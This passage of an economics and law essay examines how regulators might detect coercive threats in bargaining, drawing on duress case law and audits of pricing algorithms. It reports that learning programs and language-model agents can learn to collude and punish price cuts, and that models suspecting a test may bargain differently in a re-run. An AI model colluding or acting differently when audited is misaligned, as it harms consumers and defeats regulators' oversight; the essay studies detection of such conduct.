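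The firms that received letters didn't start competing. Winning bids stayed at about 95% of the maximum price, and the quality of the winning proposals didn't improve. Instead, the losers bid above the maximum more often, so they were certain to lose and their scores were no longer close to the winner's. Ortner and colleagues' model doesn't allow this tactic, because bidders can't bid above the maximum and the buyer cancels any auction with only one bidder.

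Bidding above the maximum amounts to not taking part, which is itself a well-known warning sign. Kawai and Nakabayashi argue that the cartels couldn't easily change the quality of their proposals in the short term, so they could pass the screen only by lowering the winner's price or by moving the losers' bids above the maximum. An enforcer that combined the two screens could have closed off the second option, which was cheaper for the cartels.

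### Could a test for threats be safe?

A safe test for bargains is one that innocent parties pass almost surely once there are enough data. If the enforcer allows for every possible circumstance, no safe test is useful. With no restrictions on disagreement points, every efficient split fits some disagreement point, so any record of splits that a coerced pair could produce could also have come from some innocent pair. A safe test has to pass that innocent pair, and because the enforcer sees the same record in both cases, the test also has to pass the coerced pair.

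Auctions differ from bargaining because rivals' bids are on record. A regulator can use those bids to estimate how often a firm would have won at a slightly higher price, and so judge whether its bid made sense for an honest competitor. A signed contract doesn't show what party 2 would have got by refusing it.

The enforcer therefore has to assume limits on what innocent parties could be like. Ortner and colleagues' definition allows this because a test has to be safe only in environments the regulator considers possible. One approach is to bound the parties' honest disagreement payoffs and bargaining weights. Party 1's highest innocent share is then what it would get with its best possible alternative and largest possible weight, when party 2 has its worst possible alternative. The table applies this to the two firms, whose honest split is 55–45 and whose threatened price war is worth 15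 points.

| What the enforcer assumes about innocent firms | Highest innocent share for party 1 | Points party 1 can take unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Party 1 earns 10–30 alone, party 2 earns 0–20, weights between 0.4 and 0.6 | 72 | All 15 |
| The same earnings, equal weights | 65 | 10 |
| Party 1 earns 18–22 alone, party 2 earns 8–12, equal weights | 57 | 2 |

The test has little effect unless the limits are tight, and tight limits are more likely to be wrong. If an honest firm falls outside them, the test is no longer safe, and more data will only make the enforcer more confident in its mistake.

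The enforcer could instead assume that party 1's ability to fight a price war doesn't affect the terms between innocent firms. It could then use the experiment that covers party 2's losses from a price war in a random half of the pair's contracts. Innocent firms should agree to the same average terms in both halves, so the chance of wrongly flagging them would shrink towards zero as the contracts accumulated.

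To beat this test, party 1 would also have to give up most of what it gained in the unprotected contracts, so that the two sets looked alike. It could still take a few points within the noise, but fewer as the record grew.

The test would be unsafe if party 2 could claim compensation for ordinary competition, because the promise of compensation would improve party 2's terms even if party 1 had never threatened anyone. The enforcer would have to define a price war narrowly enough to exclude any price cut that party 1 would have made for its own profit.

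## What evidence beyond the split would show a threat?

A coercer that knows the test can usually gain a few points without failing it, and a contract that fails may still have an innocent cause. Courts have dealt with suspicious contracts for centuries. Under one branch of English law, odd terms can shift the burden of explanation to the party that gained from them.

### When odd terms call for an explanation

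English courts can cancel a transaction for *undue influence* if one party obtained the other's consent by improper means. The House of Lords restated the law in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), while deciding eight appeals. In each, a wife had pledged her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or those of his company, and later said she had signed under his influence.

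Lord Nicholls began with the general rule that whoever alleges a wrong must prove it. A claimant who alleges undue influence can normally do this by proving that she trusted the other party with her financial affairs and that the transaction "calls for explanation". The court may then infer undue influence unless the other party can explain the transaction. The greater the disadvantage to the claimant, the more convincing the explanation has to be.

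He illustrated this with a case from 1881, in which an impoverished father persuaded his inexperienced children to pledge their future inheritance for his mortgage debts. The judge had no direct evidence of pressure. But the father never came to court to explain himself, and the children won.

Neither element is enough alone. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to presume undue influence behind every Christmas present from a child to a parent. Counting only what a wife personally receives makes her guarantee look worse than it is, because the family may live on the income from her husband's business.

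An enforcer could use the same structure for threats, replacing the relationship of trust with the power to do harm. Suppose party 1 could fight a price war in only 500 of the 10,000 pairs of firms, and those 500 include all 100 coerced pairs. With one contract per pair and the earlier cutoff of about 71.5, the enforcer would question 44 coerced pairs and 20 innocent ones, so 69% of the pairs it questioned would be guilty, compared with 8% when it applied the cutoff to all 10,000 pairs.

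Party 1 would then have to explain why it received 70. Loan agreements can show whether party 2 was short of cash. Superior bargaining skill is harder to document, so a rule like this would sometimes penalise a firm for negotiating well.

Evidence that party 2 had a good lawyer wouldn't rule out a threat. As Lord Nicholls noted, a person can understand a transaction fully and still be acting under undue influence. This is even clearer with threats. If party 2 is threatened, it signs at 70–30 because it understands what would happen if it refused.

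### Where odd terms are not enough

The law of duress deals with threats more directly and requires more proof. As Esly (2021) explains in *When the Law Says it is Fine to be a Fool*, English courts set aside a contract if illegitimate threats or pressure induced a party to sign and the party had no alternative. Lopsided terms may suggest that a party had no good alternative, but they don't show that anyone made a threat.

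Even proof of a threat may not establish duress. Times Travel, a small family-owned agency, sold almost nothing but flights to and from Pakistan, and only one airline operated them. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2021) notes that the airline could end the agency's contract at one month's notice. After a dispute, the agency signed a new contract that gave up its claims to unpaid commission, and later argued that it had signed under duress. In *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd*, the UK Supreme Court had to decide whether a threat to do something lawful can be duress when the party making it genuinely believes it is entitled to what it demands. The court ruled for the airline. According to Travers Smith's *Lawful Act Economic Duress*, it confirmed that lawful threats can amount to duress, but only within narrow limits. Lord Atkin had said in 1937 that in such cases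 a person has to justify the demand, not the threat.

American courts are wary of inferring secret conduct from outcomes in competition cases. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2007, customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories and to obstruct new rivals. The customers pointed out that the companies had all behaved in the same way, and quoted a chief executive who had said that competing in a neighbour's territory might earn "a quick dollar" but would not be right.

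The court held that the case should not go ahead. The companies' behaviour was consistent with a conspiracy, but each might have done the same independently. A complaint has to contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. One reason for this requirement was that exchanging documents before an antitrust trial can be so expensive that defendants may pay to settle a groundless claim. Both sides accepted that some parallel conduct would plausibly suggest an agreement, such as several competitors making the same complex and unprecedented change to their pricing structure at the same time for no other discernible reason.

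*Twombly* concerns agreements between competitors, but a court that applied its reasoning to threats would probably dismiss a complaint based only on the 70–30 contract. A difference in interest rates could explain that split as well as a threatened price war could. A real victim may therefore need party 1's documents to bring the case that would force party 1 to hand them over. An authority that can demand documents before it sues doesn't have this problem, so it can make better use of a statistical screen than a private claimant can.

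### Messages and testimony

Unlike the contract, a message such as "sign at 70–30 or we will cut our prices until you close" shows what party 1 said it would do after a refusal and ties that to a demand. If the message also mentions that the price war would lose money, it largely answers Elhauge's question about whether party 1 would have fought anyway.

Many threats leave no such sentence. The officers on the roads of Aceh almost never said what would happen to a driver who didn't pay. A firm that knows the enforcer reads its messages can make the threat by telephone, or let party 2 learn from what happened to the last partner who refused. The absence of threatening messages is therefore weak evidence that there was no threat, and it gets weaker as more firms learn that their messages are monitored.

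Testimony can help show a threat, but a party that regrets a contract has a reason to claim one even if none was made. The claim alone is therefore weak evidence. Testimony is stronger when it includes details that the enforcer can check. If party 2 names the customers party 1 said it would target, and party 1's files contain a price list for exactly those customers, party 2 is much less likely to have invented the story. Real victims may also stay silent, because the threat that made them sign can deter them from complaining.

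### Preparations that pay only as leverage

Some threats need equipment. If party 1 spends 4 a year on an idle factory so that it could flood the market, the expense will appear in its accounts even if the factory never runs. The enforcer can then check what other uses the factory has. If it is worth 1 a year as insurance against breakdowns elsewhere, party 1 loses 3 a year by keeping it, unless the factory also improves the terms of some deal. The threat of a price war is worth 15 a year to party 1, which would explain the expense.

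This evidence helps separate explanations that produce identical contracts. A firm that got 70 because it was patient, or because another partner had offered it 50 a year, has no use for a loss-making factory. A factory that party 1 reopened a month before the talks and closed a month after is also more suspicious than one it has kept for twenty years.

But preparation has innocent explanations too. If demand is volatile and spare capacity is worth 6 a year, party 1 would keep the factory anyway. It might also want the factory as a deterrent. When both firms could fight a price war, the split went back to 55–45, and a firm that gave up its ability to fight would have fallen to 40. Preparation also shows only that party 1 could do harm, so the enforcer would still have to show that party 2 knew about the factory and took it into account.

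Evidence of preparation won't reveal threats that need no preparation. Someone can publish an embarrassing document without building anything first, and a software agent may already have permission to cancel a partner's orders.

A party can also prepare by weakening the other side. The UK Supreme Court has accepted that a lawful threat can be duress in only a few situations. In one of them, a party facing a legal claim uses illegitimate means to manoeuvre the claimant into a vulnerable position, then makes the claimant drop the claim. A court can then examine what the party did before the deal instead of inferring everything from the terms.

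### Asking an agent what it would do

A human manager can lie about what would have happened after a refusal, but an enforcer may be able to find this out for a software agent by inspecting it.

Reading a program's code is often a poor way to find a threat. Emilio Calvano's learning programs taught themselves to punish price cuts, but *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that an investigator would find no intent to collude in their source code. The code describes how the programs learn, not the punishment strategy they learned.

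Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose testing the finished program instead. Suppose two sellers each choose a low, middle or high price based only on the two prices from the previous period. There are nine possible pairs of prices. The auditor enters each pair into both sellers' programs, records the prices they would charge next, and draws an arrow from the old pair to the new one.

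If the sellers compete, every arrow can lead straight to the pair in which both charge the low price. If they collude with temporary punishments, both may keep charging the high price, but after any price cut both charge the low price for a period before returning to the high one, so most paths back to the high price pass through the same punishment. The auditor can see this bottleneck without knowing costs, demand or which price is the high one, even if neither seller ever cut its price in the market.

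Eschenbaum and Meylahn checked the idea on all 101 equilibria of this small game. They counted how many of the nine pairs lead through the busiest point on the way to the final outcome. The count was 1 in every equilibrium they classed as competitive and between 5 and 8 in every fully collusive one. In 1,800 runs with learning programs and fifteen prices, the measure correlated at 0.67 with how far profits exceeded the competitive level.

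The method misses permanent punishments. If both sellers would charge the low price forever after a single cut, no path leads back to the high price, and the market looks competitive. Of the 28 equilibria classed as competitive, 27 contained such a threat. The number of questions also grows quickly with the sellers' memory, from 225 for two sellers with fifteen prices and a memory of one period to more than 11 million with a memory of three. Eschenbaum and Meylahn treat a bottleneck as a reason to investigate further, since it could reflect an operational constraint or a program's arbitrary response to a situation that rarely arose. The auditor must also verify that the firm uses the program being questioned.

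That last check covers more than the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that language-model agents could keep prices high when they saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period. Agents that saw only summaries of past results, and chose a set of probabilities every 25 periods, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. An inspector who examined only the model and its prompt could therefore miss the parts of the setup that affected prices.

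An enforcer of bargains can ask party 1's agent directly what it will do if party 2 refuses. The agent has an answer even if party 2 never refuses. If party 1 has committed itself in advance, for instance with a program that automatically cuts prices when talks fail, the enforcer can read the commitment. But agents that negotiate in ordinary language can face an unlimited number of situations, so the enforcer can't ask about all of them, and an agent may not do what it says it would.

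### Running the negotiation again

The enforcer can also restore both agents with their original instructions, memory and information, and rerun the talks many times. In half of the runs, it makes the harmful option, a price war, impossible and tells both agents so, since party 2's agent would otherwise still give in.

Patience, skill and outside offers cancel out, as they do in the experiment with protected contracts. If a single run has a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the averages of 200 runs of each kind has a standard deviation of 1 point, so a shift of 15 points would be unmistakable.

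| Average split with a price war possible | Average split with a price war impossible | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 70–30 | 55–45 | The possibility of a price war moved the terms |
| 70–30 | 70–30 | Something else explains the contract, such as patience or skill |
| 55–45 | 55–45 | The re-run lacks whatever produced the real 70–30 |

The bottom row shows how the enforcer could miss a threat. If party 1's owner threatened party 2's owner over dinner, and party 2 then told its agent to accept 30 or more, the enforcer may be unable to reproduce the real terms without that instruction. If the enforcer includes the instruction, the agent will accept 30 in every run, and the contract will seem unrelated to a price war.

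Even the result in the top row doesn't prove that party 1 made a threat, because party 2's agent may have worried about a price war that nobody had mentioned. The re-run measures how much the possibility of harm affected the terms, but the enforcer needs the messages to find out whether party 1 threatened that harm.

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, raise a broader objection to testing pricing programs on simulated data. A regulator can try only a tiny fraction of the situations a program might meet, and a firm could hide bad behaviour in the rest. This is less of a problem for a re-run, which starts from a situation that really occurred. But current models often suspect that they are being tested, and an agent that suspects this may bargain differently in a re-run.

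### An audit from the seller's own records

Hartline, Long and Zhang's alternative uses data from the real market, and needs neither the code nor a simulation. In every round, the seller's algorithm logs the probability it gave to each possible price, the price it drew, and how much it sold. The regulator then calculates how much more the seller could have earned by replacing each price, wherever it was used, with the best alternative. For a seller with cost c, the gain from replacing price p with price q in one round is

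(q − c) × sales at q − (p − c) × sales at p.

The seller's *calibrated regret*, or swap regret, is the average gain per round from the best set of replacements. It is close to zero if the seller has responded to its market about as profitably as it could, whatever its rivals were doing. A seller that keeps its price high when undercutting would be more profitable has a large regret.

The log records sales only at the price the seller charged. To estimate sales at other prices, the regulator divides each observed quantity by the probability that the algorithm would charge that price. Suppose the algorithm charges a price 5% of the time and sells 0.4 units whenever it does. The regulator enters 0.4/0.05 = 8 units for those rounds and zero for the others. The average over all rounds is 0.4, which is what the seller would have sold per round if it had always charged that price. This works only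 if the algorithm has some chance of charging each price in every round, so a seller may have to add a little random experimentation.

The regulator usually doesn't know the seller's cost either. It considers a range of plausible costs and uses the one that makes the seller look best.

The test aims to pass sellers whose regret is at most r and fail those whose regret is at least 2r. With k possible prices, a highest price of P, a minimum chance m of trying each price and an error rate of α, a sufficient number of rounds is

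2 × ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)².

With ten prices up to 1, an allowed regret of 0.05, a 2% minimum chance for each price and a 5% error rate, the formula gives about 1.7 billion rounds. A seller that changed its price every minute would need more than 3,000 years to complete them, and halving the allowed regret would quadruple the number. The formula is a worst-case guarantee, so fewer rounds may be enough in practice.

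Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, removed the need to try every price. Where the seller has no data on a price, the regulator assumes the highest sales that the rest of the record allows, so missing information counts against the seller. They acknowledge that the audit still needs a lot of data and suits online markets with very frequent sales. They stress that it tests what a seller did, not what its algorithm might have done. A seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one passes if the coin selects the competitive program.

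The refined version has a weakness that also arose in choosing a reference point. In a simulation of a million rounds, two learning programs settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the highest competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At one seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, so it failed a limit of 0.006. But if the regulator thought the cost might be as high as 0.3, the estimate fell to 0.003 and the seller passed. Its prices looked competitive for a firm with higher costs, much as a coerced split looks innocent if party 1 might have had a better alternative.

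The audit can also miss coordination that doesn't appear in any single seller's record. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that bidders in an auction can profit by making their bids rise and fall together while each bidder's own record looks exactly competitive.

Failing the audit doesn't prove that a seller made a threat either. In the market where one seller drew its prices at random and the other learned to respond, neither made a threat. Hartline and his co-authors point out that the seller who drew the prices would still fail, because it could have earned more by undercutting.

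### What would carry over to bargaining

The standard itself applies well here. A party meets it by doing what is most profitable for itself given what the others are doing, which is close to selfish conduct. Party 1 would fail it by earning 15 a year in a price war when it could have earned 20 without one. As with a safe test, an honest party can meet the standard whatever its partners do.

An agent whose threats always work never meets a refusal, so its log has no record of how it responds to one, whereas a seller learns something about demand in every round. The operator of a marketplace could create refusals by secretly breaking off 2% of negotiations at random and watching what each side did next. Each breakdown would have to look like party 2's decision, since party 1 would have no reason to punish party 2 for the operator's decision. If each lost deal would have produced a surplus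 of 70, the average loss would be 1.4 per negotiation, plus the damage from any threats that party 1 carried out.

A bluffer would still pass, because it would leave party 2 alone after a refusal. Party 1 could also claim that its price cuts were profitable, just as a seller can appear to have higher costs than it does. The method might work for agents that make thousands of similar deals, but two firms that sign one joint venture will never produce enough data.

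### Taking the profit out of threats

An enforcer that can't detect threats could try to make them worthless. Suppose that when talks fail, either firm can go to an arbitrator, who must start from (20, 10) and divide the surplus equally, ignoring anything either firm could do to the other. Party 2 can then refuse 70–30 and get 45 from the arbitrator. A price war no longer improves party 1's terms, so party 1 has no reason to threaten one or pay for the means to fight it. Salvage law did something similar for the stranded whaling ship by setting a default payment for rescuers.

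The rule needs two safeguards. Party 2 must not be able to sign away its right to arbitration, and the award has to bind party 1 to leave party 2 alone. Otherwise party 1 can threaten a price war unless party 2 stays away from the arbitrator.

A fixed disagreement point is also wrong whenever the parties' honest circumstances differ from it. If party 1 really could earn 50 a year with another partner, it would normally get 70 from party 2, but the arbitrator would award it only 55. If it could earn 60 elsewhere, it would reject the 55 and leave, and the two firms would lose a venture worth 30 a year more than their alternatives combined. Firms would also have less reason to look for better alternatives.

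The arbitrator could adjust the starting point for genuine outside offers, but it would then have to distinguish a genuine offer from a letter written by a friendly company. Both firms would have good reason to spend money to influence its estimate.

Penalties based on the outcome have the same problem. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a simulated regulator that charges language-model sellers a penalty based on the damages it expects them to owe. The penalty took the largest share of profit when prices stayed above the competitive level, and shrank as prices came back down. The regulator could calculate the penalty because the competitive price in the simulation was known. To penalize a bargain this way, a regulator would need to know the split that the parties would have reached without a threat.

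Finally, a fixed starting point removes pressure that many people consider legitimate. If an arbitrator had set the terms of bus travel in Montgomery using the existing arrangements as the starting point, the passengers' boycott would have cost the bus company money without changing the award.
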